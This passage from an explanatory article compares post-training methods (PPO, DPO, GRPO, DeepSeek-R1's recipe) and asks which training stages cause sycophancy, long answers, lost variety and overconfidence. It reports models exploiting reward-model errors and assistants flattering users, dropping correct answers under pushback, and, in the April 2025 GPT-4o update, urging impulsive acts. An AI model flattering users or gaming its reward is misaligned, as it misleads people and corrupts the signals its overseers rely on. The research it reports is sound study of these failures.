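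Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer y_w by 5 nats and lowered that of the rejected answer y_l by 3. The implied scores are 0.5 and −0.3, which differ by 0.8, so the loss is 0.37. A reward model that scored the two answers 1.2 and 0.4 would have the same loss. Before training, both implied scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69.

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it is stronger when the implied scores rank the rejected answer higher. The update's weight is 0.31 in this example, but would be 0.69 if the two scores were swapped. Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

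DPO therefore needs only a set of comparisons and two models, one of them fixed.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On the Reddit summarization task from OpenAI's 2020 work, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue was weaker. The team found no setting in which a public PPO model trained on Anthropic's comparisons beat an ordinary base model, so they compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled answers instead.

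### PPO and DPO on the same data

PPO's results depend heavily on its settings, so comparing DPO with a badly tuned PPO run makes DPO look better than it is. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Code Llama 34B, Meta's programming model, on APPS, a set of programming problems. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems when allowed five attempts at each. PPO with small batches lowered this to 18.0%. PPO raised the share solved from 38.6% to 44.4% when they used much larger batches, normalised advantages and a reference model that was slowly updated towards the one in training.

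They also found a weakness in DPO's loss. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives answer C, and the only comparison ranks A above B. DPO's loss is minimized whenever the probability of B is 0, even if the trained model gives A 10% of the time and C 90%. PPO would avoid C, because the KL penalty for an answer the reference model never gives is infinite. Real language models give every answer some small probability, but DPO still has no direct information about answers outside its comparisons. In a small simulation, DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

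With the improved settings, PPO did better than DPO in dialogue and far better in programming. When both models were trained on Anthropic's comparisons, GPT-4 rated the PPO model's answer better 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%. On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, the model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted 10.

| Training of Code Llama 34B | Problems solved |
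|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% |
| DPO, repeated with new answers | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

The plain DPO model had begun to write meaningless code. Both methods used test cases to judge whether a program worked, so the quality of the judgements can't explain the gap between them. With PPO, the model could generate new programs to learn from throughout training, while plain DPO used a fixed set.

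The difference between PPO and DPO is much smaller across a wider range of tasks. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B, an open assistant based on Llama 2, with each method on the same five sets of comparisons. Across 11 tests, PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher than DPO. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

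The choice of comparisons mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With DPO, replacing Anthropic's comparisons with an equal number from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model, raised the average score from 57.8 to 61.0. In Zhipu's results for ChatGLM, PPO was only slightly ahead of DPO. A developer with a limited budget could therefore reasonably choose DPO and spend the savings on better data.

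### GRPO and other simpler algorithms

Some developers kept reinforcement learning but reduced the computation it needed. In the simplest method, REINFORCE, the model writes an answer, and training then makes that answer more likely in proportion to its reward. This works poorly when most rewards are similar, so developers usually subtract a baseline, the expected reward, from each one. PPO and Sparrow's A2C get this baseline from a value model.

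Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), needs no value model. The language model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the number of answers and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a mathematical problem, and the 4 correct ones earn 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem. Apart from the advantage, GRPO works much like PPO, with a limit on each update and a KL penalty.

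The value model is typically as large as the language model, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so removing it saves a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, because it has to predict the score of a whole answer from only part of it. However, GRPO often needs many more answers per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when a solution ends wrongly, training makes its sound steps less likely along with the error.

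*RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces reinforcement learning with a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning. The method uses answers written in advance and weights each one by exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score. With β at 1, an answer that scores 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one that scores 0. Meta's rejection sampling is a cruder version of the same idea. Du and colleagues report training more than five times faster than with GRPO and better average results than with DPO. Their method still needs a reward model, and any error in its scores directly changes how much each answer counts.

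Comparisons of these substitutes do not produce a stable ranking. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0%, supervised fine-tuning 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, came last among the five main methods at 38.7%. At 7 billion parameters, where Li did not run GRPO, SimPO came first with 85.8% and supervised fine-tuning last with 76.4%.

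Much of this probably reflects the format of the answers. Before training, Li's 3B model scored 10.7% when answers had to be in an exact format and 62.9% when any clear format counted. On MATH, a harder test, the five methods scored within about half a point of each other on a 1.5B model. Li also tried 19 alternatives to DPO's loss, and none beat the original by a statistically significant margin, but five runs of each may have been too few to detect modest improvements.

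DPO is clearly the better choice for some behaviours. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports experiments in which models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters had to base their answers on a supplied text, even where it contradicted what they had learned earlier. DPO improved this ability far more than GRPO did. The result applies to models that seldom gave the desired answer at first, because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already produces, while DPO's comparisons supply the desired ones.

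### Labels from models and rewards from programs

A developer can keep the reward model but train it on a language model's judgments instead of people's. Anthropic did this for harmlessness with Constitutional AI, and labels from models later became common for helpfulness too. Ivison and colleagues tested 14 sets of comparisons, and the best came from language models rather than from people or website votes. Scoring qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness separately and then averaging the scores also helped.

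DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model this way (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Its DeepSeek-V3 assistant judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek kept only pairs whose average scores clearly differed, and balanced the lengths of the better and worse answers. This left 66,000 pairs, about twice the number of prompts in InstructGPT's comparison set. V3 had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so earlier human judgements may have influenced the labels indirectly.

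In mathematics and programming, a developer can replace the reward model with a program that compares the language model's final answer with the known solution, or runs the language model's code on test cases. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form of this verifiable reward, which is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues used the same approach for PPO in 2024, giving 10 points to code that passed every test and 0 to code that failed any.

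DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen language models exploit the reward models' errors during long training runs. OpenAI had measured the same problem in summarization in 2020. A program that checks the final answer is much harder to exploit, but it doesn't assess the reasoning, so a model that makes two errors that cancel out still earns full reward.

The writing and brainstorming requests that dominated InstructGPT's data have no answer that a program can check. DeepSeek still used learned reward models for such requests. It added general requests and preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them risked teaching R1 to exploit the reward model.

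### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

In 2022, Anthropic left out supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations but still based its reward on human comparisons. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used neither demonstrations nor human comparisons. DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, using GRPO on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to reason first and then answer, which partly replaced the demonstrations used for InstructGPT.

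During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human participants. Its answers also grew much longer and began to include checks of earlier work and attempts at other approaches, often after the word "wait", although nobody had given it examples of this.

The DeepSeek researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning may hold back reasoning, since answers written by people often leave out the checking and reconsidering. Their results show that a model can learn to reason without this stage, but don't rule out that it had already seen such reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that V3-Base's training text contained many worked solutions, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Training may therefore have reinforced some patterns the base model already had,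 even where the model seems to have discovered them.

R1-Zero also doesn't show that every model can skip the supervised stage. The Fudan team had tried to skip it with PPO and failed, perhaps because their model was about a hundredth the size of R1-Zero or because it learned from a reward model.

R1-Zero was a poor assistant because it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read, and did badly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from the same base model in four steps, starting with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the second supervised step used about 800,000 examples, including answers DeepSeek had selected by rejection sampling.

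These are the scores of R1-Zero and of R1 after each step. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and ArenaHard uses GPT-4 to judge answers to a range of requests.

| Model | Latest training step | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1, step 1 | SFT on readable reasoning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
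| R1, step 2 | reinforcement learning for reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| R1, step 3 | SFT on reasoning and general tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1, step 4 | reinforcement learning on both | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

Training for reasoning and training for conversation had largely separate effects. Step 2 raised the mathematics score by 15 points and left instruction-following almost unchanged. Step 4, which added preference rewards, raised the ArenaHard score by nearly 17 points and the mathematics score by less than 2. The ArenaHard gain may overstate the improvement users would notice. DeepSeek collected the judgements for its reward model with ArenaHard's prompt format, so R1 was trained against a judge much like the one in the test.

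Performance and readability sometimes conflicted. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the output easier to read.

### What recent developers keep and disclose

DeepSeek's account of R1 is one of the most detailed of recent years. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 and Baidu's page on ERNIE 4.5 describe their training more briefly, but well enough to compare the main stages with those of 2022:

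| | Supervised stage | Source of the reward or preferences | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | contractors' answers | reward model trained on human rankings | PPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 | two rounds, partly on model-written answers | programs for reasoning, reward models for other tasks | GRPO |
| Gemini 2.5 | yes | reward model, with growing use of verifiable rewards | reinforcement learning |
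| ERNIE 4.5 | yes | preference data | DPO or Baidu's own method |

All three newer developers kept supervised fine-tuning and some form of training on preferences. DeepSeek and Google also kept the reward model, but used programs for part of the scoring. Human involvement has shrunk the most, at least at DeepSeek, where a model wrote many of the demonstrations and judged helpfulness.

DeepSeek often changed even the parts of the recipe it kept. It replaced the KL penalty's reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without tying it to its starting point. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also let a token become up to 11 times as likely in one round of updates, instead of PPO's usual limit of 1.2 times, because a tight limit blocked too many useful updates.

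DeepSeek's openness has limits too. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside analysis of R1, described R1-Zero's training data as coming from unknown sources. DeepSeek later added a supplement about the data to its paper.

The leading closed developers disclose much less. OpenAI and Anthropic launched ChatGPT and Claude without disclosing even the models' sizes, and Google gives only an outline of Gemini's training. When Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Claude was a product of PPO, they cited Claude's website as their source.

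This matters more now than in 2022, when training after the base model used a small share of the computation. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) finds that improvements in AI systems increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Outsiders can seldom tell which of those techniques a developer used for a closed model, or whether the developer still uses PPO.

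## Which behavioural traits come from training on human preferences?

Assistants from different developers tend to agree with users too readily, write long answers, vary little from one answer to the next, and sound surer than they should. These shared faults could come from pretraining on similar text, from supervised fine-tuning, or from RLHF, which many of these assistants went through and which researchers often blame. The most useful evidence comes from comparing versions of one model saved after each stage.

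The tendency to write long answers is the trait most clearly linked to the reward model. Training on a reward can also increase sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate, but models are often sycophantic before this training begins. Some models lose most of the variety in their answers during supervised fine-tuning, and others during preference training. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, tends to get worse between the base model and the finished assistant, but researchers have not settled which stage causes most of the decline.

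### How a reward can increase sycophancy

Suppose a user makes a false claim and asks for a comment. Before preference training, a model will sometimes agree and sometimes correct the user. If raters tend to choose the answers that agree, the reward model learns to score them higher, and reinforcement learning makes them more common.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when this happens. They start from the formula behind DPO, in which the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the rate of agreement is

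$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}[A] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{ref}}\left(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than corrections do. Suppose the reference model agrees 30% of the time, each agreeing answer scores 1, each correction scores 0.5, and β is 0.5. Then exp(r/β) is 7.39 for agreeing answers and 2.72 for corrections, and the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 54%. The same reward raises agreement by much less when the model already resists false claims. If the reference model agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to just 2.7%.

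The exponential gives extra weight to very high scores, so a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. Picking the best of many sampled answers has a similar effect. In both cases, the reward amplifies a tendency the starting model already has.

Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

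### Tests on finished assistants

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave early evidence of the problem in *Discovering language model behaviors with model-written evaluations* (2022). In their tests, a user gives a short biography that reveals a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks a multiple-choice question on that subject. Models trained with RLHF to be helpful tended to choose the option that matched the user's view.

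People seldom introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried more ordinary requests on five assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The assistants were Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B.

| What the user did | How the assistants responded |
|---|---|
| asked for feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, and said they liked or disliked it | gave more positive feedback on work the user liked and more negative feedback on work the user disliked |
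| questioned a correct answer with "Are you sure?" | often backed down; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| tentatively suggested a wrong answer | became less accurate, by up to 27% for Llama 2-Chat; GPT-4 was the most robust |
| asked for an analysis of a famous poem, crediting it to the wrong poet | often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked |

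All five assistants were sycophantic, and their three developers had trained them all with human feedback. This doesn't establish that the feedback caused the sycophancy, because the researchers tested no base models or supervised-only versions in this part of the work.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues examined the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had published with its first RLHF paper. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as Anthropic's 52B preference model.

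No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, so the data encouraged both agreeing with users and correcting their mistakes.

But agreement is often the right response, so a rater who prefers it may be rewarding accuracy. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied this method to Anthropic's comparisons, to Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, and to Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

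| Comparisons | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, for example, it was about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. But Chatbot Arena's voters also clearly favoured agreement on invalid claims about morals or relationships, which called for correction. The gap there was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

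Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation, that raters generally prefer flattery, is too simple. They add that even well-founded preferences can cause problems, because a model trained on a dataset of mostly valid claims may learn that agreement earns a reward without learning to check the claims first.

People also find it harder to reward the truth when they don't know it. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed the misconception persuasively with answers that corrected it. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it also explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer scored higher than even these corrections 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access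 also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

Two forms of sycophancy, biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a different model, repetition of mistakes and deference to suggested answers decreased. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

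Replacing human raters with a language model does not remove the risk of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3B Llama 3.2 model with GRPO, using a language model as the judge. Some of the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, while matching versions of the instructions played those values down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the emphasis than without it. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

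### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In a statement of 29 April, quoted in the OpenAI community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on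 short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks had not stopped the release. The update did well in offline tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went by the positive results. The user trial had much the same weakness as the new reward, because people who enjoy agreement will rate a more agreeable model highly.

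The episode is good evidence that the choice of reward matters in a widely used assistant. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings in particular, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test of each change separately. OpenAI also said the main reward had been holding sycophancy down, which is a reason not to blame rewards in general.

Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen stored information about a user worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a broad effect across 14 models. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points, without further training.

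### Sycophancy before preference training

Few developers release the intermediate versions of their models, so for years researchers could seldom check when sycophancy appears. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did so with three open models whose developers had published a version after each stage: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They used three tests:

- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user pushes back.
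- The Perez test, taken from the 2022 work at Anthropic, measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion. A score of 50% would be neutral.
- ELEPHANT covers personal advice and measures how often a model validates the user, avoids giving direct guidance, or accepts a questionable premise.

These are the percentages of sycophantic answers, so higher is worse:

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
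|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
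| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On personal advice, nearly all the increase had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The base models already agreed with the user's opinion over 70% of the time, and they gave up correct answers more often than any later version in the table.

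The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose score on the Perez test rose by 11.7 points in the final stage of training. That stage uses rewards that a program can verify, so it involves no human preferences.

Yang and colleagues also looked at the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers disagreeing. Pushing SmolLM3's activations along this direction raised its sycophancy score, as judged by a language model, from 23 to almost 50 out of 100. The researchers then measured how strongly examples from each training stage activated the direction. Supervised and preference examples had similar average scores in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, while OLMo 3's preference examples scored somewhat higher. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model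 all came from the supervised stage. Within the preference data, the answers that people or models chose scored higher than the ones they rejected, so that data did favour agreement to some degree.

These findings are strong evidence against the idea that sycophancy begins with preference training. They are weaker evidence about PPO, because all three models learned from preferences through DPO or a related method, without a separate reward model. The models are also small. Much of their supervised data came from larger assistants that had been trained on preferences, so RLHF could have affected these models indirectly, through the answers they imitated.

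Shapira and colleagues' formula is compatible with all this. It predicts an increase in sycophancy only when the reward favours agreement, and it does not specify how much agreement the starting model already shows. Preference training can therefore increase sycophancy, as it probably did in GPT-4o, without being its main source in most assistants.

### Longer answers

A reward model learns any feature that helps it predict people's choices. Longer answers often contain more information, so people choose them slightly more than half the time, and length is much easier for a model to detect than quality. PPO can then raise the reward by making answers longer, whether or not they get better.

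In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's benefit came from longer responses. They trained 7B LLaMA models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and model-generated preferences on conversations (RLCD).

To separate length from quality, they grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each band. If PPO had improved the answers themselves, rewards should have risen within the bands. If it had only made them longer, answers should have moved to higher-scoring bands. They also ran PPO with no reward model, using a simple target for length instead:

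$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here len(y) is the number of tokens in the answer and L is the target. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5, whatever they contain.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens after SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
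| PPO's answer preferred to SFT's | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length-only PPO's answer preferred to SFT's | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Training towards a target length worked about as well as training with a learned reward model on all three datasets. However, OpenAI's models judged the answers instead of humans, and those models may themselves favour long answers.

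That bias can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave longer text than length-only training did (141 tokens against 118), but the judges liked it less. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from padding or repeating itself, so it had to become more descriptive to reach its target.

The researchers traced the problem mainly to the reward model. On WebGPT, its scores correlated with length at 0.72, even though the longer answer had won only 55.7% of the comparisons. In the comparisons that were easiest to learn, the longer answer had mostly won, and the reward model learned little from the rest.

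They then changed the comparisons and kept the rest of the training the same. On Stack, they removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than they lost, as Zhipu later did for ChatGLM. The average answer after PPO shrank from 257 tokens to 148, which was shorter than before PPO, and the judges preferred the new answers to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. The researchers altered the reward and saw the trait disappear, which is evidence that studies of sycophancy mostly lack. The change did not work on every dataset. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the scores still followed length closely.

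Tripling the KL penalty also shortened the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the judges preferred the answers from standard PPO. None of the changes worked well on all three datasets.

DeepSeek was still correcting for length in R1's reward model in 2025. Answers can also grow longer without a reward model, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did. DPO, which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, lengthened ChatGLM's answers more than PPO did, so a bias toward length can also pass from the comparisons to the assistant without a reward model.

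### Less variety

An ordinary reward scores each answer on its own, with no bonus for differing from other answers. Without other constraints, training would end with the model giving the highest-scoring answer every time. The KL penalty prevents this, but the model still shifts probability towards answers that score well.

Raters' tastes can make the narrowing worse. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that people favour text that feels familiar and typical. Suppose the reward for an answer therefore includes a bonus α log π_ref(y|x), which is higher for answers the reference model finds more likely. Among answers that are equally good otherwise, the best model is then

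$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y\mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model opens a story in three ways, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and training changes the probabilities to 78%, 20% and 2%. The rarest opening almost vanishes, although nobody thought it was worse in any other respect.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several answers. In its experiments, RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning on inputs unlike the training data, but its output was less varied. A developer of a customer-service assistant might accept that trade-off, but someone who wants ten different ideas for a story would not.

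Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce variety, because it trains a model to imitate one style of answer. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured variety in both next-token predictions and finished answers, and found that the supervised and reward-based stages affected the two differently. Conclusions about a stage can therefore depend on which kind of variety a study measures.

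The order and content of the training stages also affect how varied a model's outputs are. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two related lines of models, called Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct did so in DPO. DPO reduced variety less in Think, which had little left, and slightly increased it on three mathematics and coding tasks.

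A third model, RL-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning but neither of the earlier stages. It kept 93% of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. Reinforcement learning made Think's answers more varied in meaning on most tasks. But it made Instruct's answers less varied on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing 37% of the base model's variety as its answers converged on one successful method. This narrowing does little harm when every problem has one right answer.

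Preference training was the main cause of lost variety in one of these model lines and a minor cause in the other. Even the models that had lost variety could still write stories with different events, although the stories had become more alike in overall meaning.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models from different developers also often give similar answers to the same open-ended request. Raters with similar tastes could cause this, but so could overlapping pretraining data or supervised training on another assistant's answers. Comparing finished assistants isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

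### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Next-token training encourages this because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Training on a reward doesn't encourage calibration in this way.

Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and A is right 70% of the time on similar questions. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Sampling in proportion to these probabilities is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while always choosing A is right 70% of the time, so the reward favours always choosing A. With a KL penalty at β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of A by exp((0.7 − 0.3)/0.2), or 7.4, which raises the model's probability for A to 95%. The model is now right more often,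 but its 95% probability for A overstates the 70% chance that A is right.

This is the same concentration of probability that reduces variety, and the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists both as limitations of RLHF models. People can also encourage overconfidence by what they choose to reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model trained to do well on such tests does best by always guessing.

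An early and much-cited example comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, but the post-trained model was noticeably worse. OpenAI compared the model only before and after post-training, so the plots don't separate the effect of PPO from that of supervised fine-tuning.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the Llama 2 base model with Llama 2-Chat by asking each question in several wordings. If a model has learned the underlying concept, its answers should vary no more between wordings than when the same wording is repeated. Llama 2-Chat was consistently more sensitive to wording than the base model. The base model was also well calibrated on a single wording, since combining several hardly improved its calibration. The same difficulty applies here, because Llama 2-Chat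 had been through supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and PPO, and any of them could have caused the change.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models, when asked for their confidence, were worse calibrated than base models with or without the chat format. This points to the training rather than the format as the cause. The format still had some influence, since instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own reply than in the same answer presented as part of the user's message.

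Researchers have begun to examine each training stage separately. *BaseCal* (2026) plots the calibration of OLMo 2 after successive stages and cites evidence of overconfidence after both instruction tuning and RLHF. It proposes using the base model to correct the assistant's confidence, which can help only if the base model is better calibrated than the assistant.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with DPO as well. It measured calibration over the meaning of answers, so that two wordings of the same answer count as one. As the researchers had predicted, base models were calibrated in this sense when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. They conclude that post-training can break this calibration.

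Their results also show that base models, which had no preference training, became badly calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering a mathematical question. In this case the models were underconfident. Poor calibration in an assistant that reasons at length therefore does not by itself show that its reward model was at fault.

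## Which traits came from shared guidelines, data and model outputs?

PPO and DPO make an assistant more likely to give whatever answers people prefer or reward models score higher. The same algorithm can train one assistant to discuss a sensitive subject and another to refuse. Developers shape this behavior through their instructions to annotators, their choice of annotators and the text they use for fine-tuning.

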